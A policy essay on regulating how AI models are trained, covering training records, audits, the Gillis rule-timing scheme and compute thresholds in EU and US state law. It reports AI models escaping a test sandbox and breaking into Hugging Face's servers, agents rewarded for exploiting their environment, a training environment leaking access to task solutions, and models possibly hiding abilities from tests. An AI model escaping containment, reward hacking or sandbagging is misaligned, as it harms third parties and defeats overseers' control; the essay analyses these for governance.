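# Regulating how AI models are trained, and auditing the training in practice

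## How a model is trained and where a regulator can step in

Pre-production regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the development of an AI model before its release, including its training and the data it learns from. Most AI rules are output regulation, which covers what a finished system produces or how people use it. For example, if a bank uses a computer program to screen loan applications, an output rule might penalise the bank if the program turns down too many applicants from one ethnic group. A pre-production rule might forbid the bank from giving the program any data on ethnicity.

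The models discussed here are mostly large language models. They generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Their predictions depend on their parameters, which are numbers that a computer adjusts during training. The EU's AI Act uses the broader term "general-purpose AI model" for any model that can do many different tasks. The developer is the company or other body that trains the model. A training run is one continuous computation that adjusts the parameters using data.

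An invented model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens from 20 billion documents, shows the scale of these quantities. Its average document is 1,000 tokens long, about the length of a newspaper article. These proportions are realistic. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents a model with 375 billion parameters that learned from 15.1 trillion tokens in its main training stage, and the team's web collection held 7.75 billion documents of about 870 tokens each. The team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also released its data, code, logs and intermediate versions of the model. Few developers do that, so commercial laboratories' records may be more or less complete than those described below.

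The training record consists of the data list, code, settings, logs and saved copies of the model. Mitchell (2023) proposed in *The Pillars of a Rights-Based Approach to AI Development* that regulators require documentation from every stage of development. Engineers already keep many records for their own purposes, such as restarting a crashed job, but a regulator who relies on those files will lack whatever the engineers didn't keep.

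### Collecting and filtering data

A data team usually starts with crawls, which are bulk copies of public web pages, and adds sources such as scientific papers, court opinions and computer code. It then decides what to remove. The K2 Team ran its web pages through a language detector, a filter on web addresses, a line-by-line clean-up, a quality filter and a step that removes personal information. It deleted duplicates across the whole collection, using a ranking of sources to decide which copy to keep. Three automatic classifiers then scored each document, and the best of the three scores determined its quality tier. About 947 million documents were placed in the top tier and just over a billion in the lowest.

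At one document per second, a person would need about 630 years to read the example model's 20 billion documents, so nobody reads them all. Developers instead make the main decisions about the data by setting thresholds and writing filter code, though the K2 Team reports that inspecting random samples by hand exposed many faults in its pipeline.

About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 training data were synthetic, meaning that other models wrote them. The team deliberately left most of this material unchecked, without comparing the mathematical solutions with reference answers or running the generated code, because a solution that ends in a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps. For an outsider, a list of sources is incomplete unless it also names the models that wrote the synthetic part and the instructions they received.

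Researchers also choose the mix, the share of each kind of text, largely by experimenting on small models, but the results may not hold for larger ones. The K2 Team predicted that the mix that scored best in its runs with 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of three at 32 billion. This stage produces a list of sources, the filter code, quality labels for each document, the chosen mix and the results of the small experiments.

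### Pre-training

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the computer measures the error (the loss) and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Each adjustment, made over a large batch of text, is called a step. The K2 Team's largest model processed 33.5 million tokens per step. At that rate, the example model needs about 596,000 steps.

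Most of the computing budget goes to this stage, so senior researchers and managers decide the model's size, the amount of data and the hardware in advance. Because developers already allocate computing power before a large run, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start.

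During the run the computer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at one moment in training. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, deleted older ones to free storage, and usually kept one every 5,000 steps as a milestone. On the same schedule the example model would produce nearly 2,400 checkpoints and keep about 120, so an auditor who arrives after the run would find one in twenty. At two bytes per parameter each checkpoint takes 400 gigabytes, so the full set would fill almost 1,000 terabytes and the milestones about 48.

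The logs also contain abandoned branches. When the loss spikes, an automatic monitor restarts the run from a recent checkpoint, and engineers sometimes take it back further. On its largest model, the K2 Team counted 40 of these deeper rollbacks. At one point the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before engineers went back another 500 steps and got past the problem. In the first phase of pre-training, 69 per cent of the loss spikes were on branches that the team later abandoned. A log of only the successful path would omit those spikes and the human decisions about what to discard.

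The data can also change during training. After 7.05 trillion tokens, the team switched to a new mix with more web text and less raw source code. A data plan filed with a regulator on the first day would have been out of date before training was half finished.

The model was then trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including long documents and transcripts of AI agents at work. Developers call this stage mid-training. It still uses next-token prediction, so it is best thought of as the last part of pre-training, but it already steers the model towards particular kinds of behaviour.

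### Post-training by examples

After pre-training, a model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Later stages, called post-training, shape its behaviour. Capability gains increasingly come from these stages, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international scientific assessment of that name.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects demonstrations of good answers and trains the model to imitate them. A related method uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. A post-training team chooses the demonstrations and thereby shapes how the model answers. The K2 Team accepted 16.6 million examples from 30 public datasets. For each dataset, it saved the accepted conversations, a sample of the rejected ones, and a summary with exact counts and settings.

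AI agents did part of this work by writing the code that converted each dataset into a common format. A shared checking program then accepted or rejected examples based on their structure and format, and the team barred the agents from changing its rules without human approval. The program does not test whether an answer is true, so the number of accepted examples is not evidence of their quality.

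Developers can save checkpoints at each stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on another fully open model, lists releases from pre-training, mid-training, fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, along with the settings and data mixtures.

### Post-training by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. The computer then adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the K2 Team's version the model makes several attempts at each task, and attempt *i*, with score *r*ᵢ, receives the weight

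*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the scores) / standard deviation of the scores.

If one attempt out of four scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful one and less likely to produce attempts like the failures, so what the model learns depends on the grader's scores. When all attempts score the same, there is nothing to learn from the group, so the team discards it.

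For some tasks, the K2 Team scored answers with programs that count how many formatting instructions each answer obeys. For others, a language model judged the answer against a known solution or inspected the files that the trained model had produced. Under one scoring rule for questions with a known answer, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0, and saying "I don't know" 0.25. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance whenever the model has more than a one-in-four chance of being right. Someone on the post-training team chose the 0.25, a policy decision that helps determine how readily the model will say it does not know.

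Reinforcement learning leaves behind task lists, grader code, the instructions given to any judging model, scores and transcripts. The K2 Team archives the messages, tool calls and reasoning from each episode and drops much of the rest. The exact tokens and probabilities are sent to the training system separately. An auditor with only the archive could read what the model did but could not recompute how its parameters changed.

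The order of the stages varies. The K2 Team began with reinforcement learning on five separate copies of its largest model, then merged the copies in a few minutes and finished with supervised fine-tuning. All of this took 13.3 days of running time, 4.7 of them for reinforcement learning, which leaves little time for anyone who hopes to observe the training.

### Internal use and release

A developer's own staff can use a model before any customer does, for example to write code or produce training data. Managers decide who may use it and which company systems it may reach. The records of this stage are access permissions, usage logs and internal test reports. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a model can do harm even if the developer never releases it, and that developers might keep some dangerous systems for internal use only. Most third-party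 evaluators have worked without access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), and the first pilot of an assessment from inside a developer took place only in March 2026.

Release means offering the model to others, either through an online service or by publishing the parameters. Company leaders decide whether to release a model, normally after seeing test results, and the developer writes documentation for customers and authorities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a *Model Documentation Form* that covers architecture, training methods, data sources and energy use, as The Decoder, a technology news site, reported. Companies that build on the model should receive their part of the documentation without asking, while the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, gets its part only on request.

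Developers often keep training a model after its release. The European Commission treats further development by the same developer as part of one model's lifecycle, which it considers to begin with the large pre-training run. Developers do much of their data filtering, and run the small experiments that determine the data mix, before the lifecycle begins, but they must still publish a summary of the training content.

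### Three moments for a rule

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) sorts rules by when they apply, using the example of a lender that approves loans by algorithm. Under an ex-ante rule, which applies before training, the regulator bans certain inputs, such as protected personal characteristics. Under an ex-interim rule, which applies after training but before release, the regulator runs the finished algorithm through a simulated downturn and decides whether the lender may use it. Under an ex-post rule, which applies after release, the regulator compares the loans that different groups received and penalises the lender if the gap is too wide.

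They state the difference formally. Let *f* be the lending rule, which turns an applicant's financial history into a decision to lend or refuse.

- Ex-ante, *f* must belong to a set *F*₀ that the regulator fixes before any training data exist.
- Ex-interim, *f* must belong to a set *F*(τ) that can depend on the training data τ. The regulator can therefore ask whether the lender, knowing what it knew, had a better rule available.
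- Ex-post, the regulator looks at the outcome *g*(*f*, θ) and asks whether it falls in an acceptable range. Here θ is the state of the world after release, including who applies and how the economy fares.

The lender controls *f* but not θ, a point that carries much of the argument for regulating early.

A regulator can check compliance with a rule at the stage where the rule applies or at a later stage, but not earlier. This leaves six workable combinations of when a rule applies and when it is checked. The table follows examples from Gillis and colleagues.

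| Rule applies | Check before training | Check before release | Check after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | A licensing body reviews the planned inputs | An assessor confirms that the developer left out banned inputs | An investigator looks for banned inputs once harm appears |
| After training, before release | Impossible | The developer reports an explanation of the model's workings | A regulator asks whether faulty training caused unequal results |
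| After release | Impossible | Impossible | A regulator measures the effect on different groups |

A language model fits this scheme less neatly than a lending rule does. For the example model, a ban on pirated books would be ex-ante, a compulsory test for dangerous abilities before release would be ex-interim, and liability for damage would be ex-post. But training involves hundreds of thousands of steps and several changes of method between the start of pre-training and release, and a regulator could ask to see any surviving checkpoint. Gillis and colleagues admit that small-scale internal testing blurs the border between development and deployment. Internal use blurs it further, since the company may already be using a finished model for real work. Drawing the line at release is clearer, but it counts that use as happening before deployment.

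### Process audits and model evaluations

Inspectors can examine how a model is made or the model itself. A process audit checks whether the developer trained the model as it claims and as the rules require. A model evaluation tests what the model does. Brundage and colleagues use slightly different terms. For them, verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for computing power, and evaluation means measuring the properties of a model or an organisation. Their "audit" includes both.

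*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) describes a hypothetical insurance agency that sets premiums with AI and receives complaints about high prices. An auditor submits a batch of test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town consistently get worse offers. This evaluation establishes the unfair result but doesn't explain it. To find out what the agency should repair, the auditor needs access to its systems and development practices. With that access, the auditor finds that the model relies on old data from a time when those areas had many young drivers and more reported accidents.

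Testing a model and inspecting its training records can't replace each other, and the K2 Team's account of its own work includes a case where each would have fallen short. Partway through mid-training, one of its smaller models dropped by about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and by 15 on school mathematics, then recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. The training loss showed no corresponding spike, so an auditor with a perfect copy of the loss log would have missed the drop. During reinforcement learning, the isolated computers on which the model practised accidentally held a password-like token that opened the team's private code repositories, where solutions to the tasks were stored. An evaluation of the finished model might have found oddly uneven skills, but an auditor would have needed the access settings and the transcripts to learn why.

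## Whether to regulate the training or only the results

Testing a finished model and inspecting its training reveal different faults, but that alone does not justify a law about training. Such a law costs developers money and limits how they work, so its supporters have to show that regulating only the results would fail to prevent serious harm. They have four main arguments, which rest on different premises and support different rules.

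### Faults that tests miss

Regulators have more reason to look at training if tests just before release can't find everything dangerous about a model. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, gives several reasons to think they can't. Users got past ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its launch, although OpenAI had tested it beforehand. Further training can remove a developer's precautions for as little as $200, and connecting a model to extra tools can bring out abilities it did not show alone. Janků also expects sufficiently advanced models to recognise tests and hide what they can do, and sees early signs of this.

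The argument also depends on a weaker premise, that rules on training would catch what the tests miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a model's abilities are hardest to establish while it is still in training, and may not be settled until training ends. Training records help in a narrower way. If they show an inspector that the practice tasks included questions from a well-known safety test, a good score on that test means little. The argument therefore supports access to records more than it supports Janků's own proposal, that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build and demand safety guarantees before development starts.

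### Harm before release

A model can do damage while only its developer has access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for help with the test. Hugging Face reported the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had done it (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched that month, and a more capable research model that it used only internally. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to the research model in its technical report.

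*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the internet. After another alert on 27 June, the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The models went on to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and download four private code repositories. *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its model development in August while it overhauled its research and training systems.

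A rule that takes effect at release would not have covered the internal model, and Constantin reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover it either. But the harm happened during a test, so the most direct remedies are better isolation, a duty to stop after an alert and a duty to report. A regulator could require all of these without telling developers how to train. Training is still relevant because OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and an inspector who examined the rewards might have seen this earlier. It is less certain that anyone would have acted on it, since OpenAI's own staff saw the models escaping and let the evaluation run.

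### Wrongs in the training itself

Some wrongs occur while a model is being made, before it produces any answers. *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists poor labour practices, environmental damage and the improper use of personal data or protected works among the harms of making AI. Suppose that 2 million of the example model's 20 billion documents contain medical details that the developer had no right to use. The developer has misused those records even if the model never repeats them, in which case a test of its answers would not reveal the misuse.

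Collecting the data can be dangerous too. Gillis and colleagues give the example of biometric data, such as fingerprints, which someone could steal from the developer. For such data, a regulator has good reason to check before collection starts.

This argument is the most secure of the four because it doesn't depend on any forecast of what AI will be able to do. It also justifies the least regulation, since a law against misusing medical records gives a regulator no reason to limit the size of a training run or approve a grader.

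### Safety built into production

The fourth argument comes from other industries, and supporters most often cite medicines. A factory that makes injections cannot test every vial for sterility, because the test uses up the vial. If one vial in a thousand is contaminated, a random sample of 20 will miss the problem about 98 per cent of the time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made the general point in its *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987): "quality cannot be inspected or tested into the finished product".

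Process validation is the alternative. The manufacturer gathers evidence, from the design of the process through to routine production, that its method reliably makes a good product. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) divides the work into three stages:

1. In process design, the manufacturer learns which variables matter and how to control them. A tablet maker might vary the mixing time and the moisture, for instance, and measure how evenly the active ingredient spreads.
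2. In process qualification, it checks that the buildings, equipment and method give the same result at commercial scale.
3. In continued verification, it monitors normal production for drift.

Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if the drug itself has no fault.

The FDA supervises product development as well as manufacturing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts, describes a series of approval gates for new drugs and high-risk medical devices. The developer agrees its test methods with the FDA and must prove safety and efficacy before testing a product on people, and again before selling it. The FDA can also inspect a drug company's data, processes and systems at will. For AI, the institute recommends that regulators require advance notice of large training runs, documentation of datasets, and approval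 before a model goes on the market. Under this proposal, developers would have to inform regulators about training but would not need their permission to train.

The comparison with medicines has a serious weakness. The FDA expects a manufacturer to understand the sources of variation in its process, and warns that qualification without this understanding may not assure quality. AI developers often lack this understanding. The K2 Team, for example, had trouble with data mixes and a sudden drop in test scores. In post-training, too, developers do not reliably get the behaviour they try to teach. The Interconnects newsletter article *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs* finds it unclear whether Anthropic's "constitutional" method, which trains a model using a written list of principles, produces behaviour that matches the list.

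End tests also fail for different reasons in the two industries. Vials differ from one another, so a sample can miss the bad one, and a consistent process solves that problem. All copies of a model have the same parameters, but users can give it an unlimited variety of instructions and tools, and testers can't try them all even if the training process is perfectly consistent.

Regulators of AI training could adopt the first stage of the rules for medicines, the duty to experiment and record what was learned, along with the power to inspect. They could not prescribe a fixed recipe for safe training, because nobody has one.

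### Regulating uses instead

Opponents of rules on models and their training often reply that the danger lies in what people do with a model. The Interconnects article argues that most harm comes from misuse and from existing problems that AI makes worse, so the law should concentrate on applications. Its author would change position if there were evidence that the most advanced models make a real difference to biological or cyber risks. As a light first step, the article suggests requiring developers to publish a model specification, which describes how a model should behave. This would reveal little about trade secrets, and the developer could bear more of the liability if people cause harm by exploiting behaviour that the developer intended.

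Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that rules on use are poorly suited to some risks. If training has left a model inclined to deceive, a customer cannot detect this and may be the one deceived. Rules on use can also reach much further than lawmakers intend. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

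The reply succeeds for the most dangerous systems. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of evidence Interconnects asked for, and it involved no customer whose use a law could have regulated. The objection still applies to unfair lending or hiring, because the harm depends on how a particular bank or employer uses the system.

### The missing standard for safe training

People who accept that training creates risks may still doubt that a regulator could write a rule for it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines four proposals for US law: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It finds no technical consensus on the standards that would turn aims such as trustworthiness into requirements. This is a bigger problem for licensing than for the other proposals, because the licensing body needs a standard that applies however the model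 is eventually used. Aims can also conflict, so a rule that requires safety, privacy, accuracy and fairness all at once may be impossible to obey.

The best answer is to require something less than a safe method, such as what Gillis and colleagues call evaluation obligations. These require a company to identify risks or document its work without dictating the outcome, whereas mandates prescribe conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly think that the main task of regulation, for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. They warn against a law that applies only once a developer finds a dangerous property in its model, since developers would then have a reason not to look.

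This answer supports record-keeping, disclosure and inspection, but a developer could meet all those duties and still train a dangerous model. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that no US law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. But a law requiring adequate practices would again raise the question of what counts as adequate. Nobody has a general answer, though a regulator can still prohibit specific failures, such as continuing a test after the model has escaped.

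### Ageing rules and the case for regulating companies

Methods of developing AI also change faster than laws do. Large pre-training runs looked like a convenient target because regulators could track the computing resources and roughly predict what the resulting model would be able to do (Caputo 2025). But developers have been finding other ways to improve models. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on models trained with very large amounts of computation. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to extra computing time when answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered the smaller version, o1-mini, although it beat many leading models at mathematics and coding.

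Their solution is to regulate companies. In their sample wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. A covered company might have to report regularly on new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or using. Stricter versions could require a chief risk officer or independent auditors.

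They take the idea from banking and insurance, where products change quickly and a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrast this with medicines, where development changes little from year to year and the company rarely does anything that makes a pill more dangerous after it has left the factory. Under their approach, nobody has to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. The approach also covers risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as a disloyal employee or a stolen algorithm. Such a law would have covered OpenAI's internal research model from the start.

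Company-based regulation mainly changes who has to obey rules on training, though it is sometimes presented as an alternative to them. Regulators can still regulate a covered company's training methods, and they still have difficulty saying what a safe method is.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their plan. The first is that a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. They reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms. That seems right. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the limit. They admit they have no very good answer to this, and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. That might reduce the damage, but it would not bring the smaller developers under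 supervision.

### Small developers and inexperienced regulators

Compliance costs are hardest on companies with few staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that FDA-style oversight could reduce the number of developers and benefit large existing companies, and Guha and colleagues raise the same concern about licensing. The usual response is to exempt smaller developers. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that a threshold based on computing power does this automatically, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A spending threshold of $1 billion would exempt more developers.

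Exemptions resolve the objection for small developers but not for large open ones, which publish their models' parameters. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to be able to make developers withdraw a harmful model. A developer can't withdraw a model that other people have already downloaded, so a strict version of the rule would effectively ban open release. Documentation duties are much easier to meet for a group like the K2 Team, which already publishes its data and logs.

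The remaining doubt is whether regulators have enough expertise. Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure achieves little unless the agency knows what to ask for and can verify what it receives. The Ada Lovelace Institute replies that governments can pay for expertise, partly through fees on developers. Its benchmarks are Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, with revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, with about £90 million and 700 staff. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, discusses a self-regulatory body, supervised by the government, whose rules would bind all developers of the most advanced models. This body would draw on the industry's knowledge, but critics fear that the industry would control it.

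Neither reply is complete. A regulator with enough money can hire engineers, but even the FDA sometimes depends on industry expertise in new fields, and AI companies hold most of the knowledge in their field. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, regards rules on domestic uses of AI as broadly feasible, but thinks that attempts to control development at the global frontier face a verification problem unlike those of earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. This problem most weakens the case for international limits. A national regulator can at least demand records from companies on its own territory, though it still needs a way to tell whether the records are accurate.

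### An early ban compared with an inspection

Gillis and colleagues give a numerical example of the choice between acting before training and inspecting the trained model. Their lender can adopt a risky rule, which gives credit to many people, or a conservative one. A third, imprecise rule is worse for everybody. If the economy does well, the risky rule is worth 6 to the lender and 5 to the regulator, who wants people to have access to credit. If it does badly, the risky rule is worth 2 to the lender but −1 to the regulator, because borrowers default. The conservative rule is worth 4 to the lender in a good economy and 1 in a bad one, and 2 to the regulator in both.

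The training data help predict whether good or bad times will follow. They look promising three times out of four, and good times then follow with a probability of two-thirds. When the data do not look promising, bad times are certain. The regulator wants the lender to take the risk only when the data look promising, but the lender always prefers to take it. An inspection costs the regulator *c*, and the averages are as follows.

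| Regime | Lender's profit | Regulator's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 2 |
| Ban on the risky rule before training | 2.5 | 2 |
| Heavy penalty after a bad outcome | 2.5 | 2 |
| Inspection of every trained model | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c* |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c*/4 |

The early ban leaves the lender 1.5 worse off and the regulator no better off, because it forbids the risk even when the risk is worth taking. Inspection lets the regulator act on the data, and it beats the ban whenever *c* is below 0.75. Inspecting only after a bad outcome is even cheaper, because the threat of inspection is enough to make the lender comply.

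These results depend on the risky rule doing only modest damage. If the regulator loses 5 in bad times instead of 1, the conservative rule becomes the better choice even when the data look promising (2 against about 1.67). The ban then raises the regulator's benefit from 0 to 2, and an inspection would only add its own cost. Waiting for a bad outcome before inspecting also makes little sense when that outcome could be a catastrophe. The case for early prohibitions is strongest when the worst result is very bad and little that the developer learns during training would change the decision.

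A ban also has to prevent the harm it aims at. Guha and colleagues call the failure to do so regulatory mismatch, and use biological weapons as an example. They found that Wikipedia contained pointers similar to the chatbot answers that had caused alarm, so restricting the chatbots might have imposed the burdens of a ban without the benefit. They tested the ChatGPT of its day, and their finding may not hold for much stronger models, but a regulator should make the same comparison before prohibiting anything.

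Two of the lending example's assumptions need changing for a large language model. Gillis and colleagues assume the regulator can check early rules for free, which is reasonable when a lender leaves one column out of a spreadsheet but not when a developer has to keep certain material out of 20 billion documents. They also assume at first that an inspector can tell a risky rule from a conservative one. They later explain that a regulator may have to work from a simplified description of a complex model, and that the inspection is useless if the description makes the two rules look alike. An inspection just before release also can't undo harm that happens earlier, as it did at Hugging Face. The regulator would need to inspect the model during development and have records that show what the developer was rewarding it for.

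## Deciding which training runs are covered and what must be reported first

A regulator can inspect a model during development only if it knows the model is being developed. Legislators therefore need a test that developers can apply to their own plans before training starts. Most have based this test on the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

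### Why laws count computation

Models generally become more capable as developers make them larger and train them on more data, and both changes require more computation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) notes that developers can measure computation early and that outsiders can verify it. The European Commission decided it could not list every task a general-purpose model must be able to perform. It chose computation instead because this combines model size and the amount of data in one number, though the Commission admits the number is an imperfect guide to ability.

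For many large language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training the example model therefore takes 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

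The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of them for each one. If the example model used 30 billion per token, the figure would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴. Two models of the same advertised size can therefore be on different sides of a legal threshold.

Developers can also estimate a run's total computation from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, has a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the example run takes about 13.5 million chip-hours, or 56 days on 10,000 chips. An auditor can check the two estimates against each other, since one comes from the model's design and the other from the data centre's records.

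The Commission allows compute estimates to be off by 30 per cent in either direction. Even with that error, the example model's true figure would be at least 1.7 × 10²⁵, which is above 10²⁵, the most important compute threshold in EU law. But a developer that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith may actually use slightly more than the threshold.

### The laws that apply to the example model

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Computation | Other tests | Example model |
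|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | In force | More than 10²³ | Generates language, or images or video from text | Covered |
| EU, systemic risk | In force | More than 10²⁵ | The Commission can also designate a model | Covered |
| California, SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ | Fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Not covered |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Not covered |
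| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027, some duties in 2028 | More than 10²⁶ | Fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Not covered |

The EU's lower threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines and is only indicative. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The duties to document a model, summarise its training content and adopt a copyright policy start at this threshold.

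The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and therefore carries "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The exemptions for open models do not apply at this level.

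The 10²⁵ figure dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The law as of 27 July 2026, shown on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still uses the 2023 figure and requires the Commission to change it when technology makes that necessary.

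### The EU's two-week notice

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Because the Commission expects an estimate before the large pre-training run, the notice can be due before training starts. The example model would reach the threshold after 8.3 trillion tokens, on day 23 of its 56-day run. If the two weeks started only then, the Commission might not receive the notice until day 37. A developer whose first estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the model's total compute, including any training after release.

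In the notice, the developer gives the estimated computation to two significant figures and explains how it reached the number. It does not have to wait for permission to train. An inspector could not tell from the notice alone which data the model will learn from or how the developer will reward it, though the AI Office encourages informal contact during training.

A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the amount of computation used to train it. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores, and cannot base its argument on planned safeguards. The systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. The example model's developer might have a reasonable case, because the Commission compares models with the most advanced current ones, and some of those are trained with more than four times as much computation.

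Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California, New York and Illinois

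California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The example model uses less than a quarter of that. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. All frontier developers must publish a basic report when they release a model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

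SB 53 does not require a developer to announce a training run in advance. The state may not learn of a model until the developer releases it, unless there is an incident or the developer mentions the model in its reports on internal use.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 adopted California's definition of a frontier model. They also replaced the cost test with the $500 million revenue test, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE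 Act* (2026) had said they would. The state's financial regulator can write further rules.

Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes it as modelled on California's law, with the same revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that disclosure duties and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and large developers' risk plans and annual audits start a year later. California's AB 1 has a lower computation threshold than these three acts.

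State laws also face federal opposition. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

### Two earlier American attempts

US President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about any model they were training, or planning to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California later adopted the 10²⁶ threshold but did not require developers to give advance notice.

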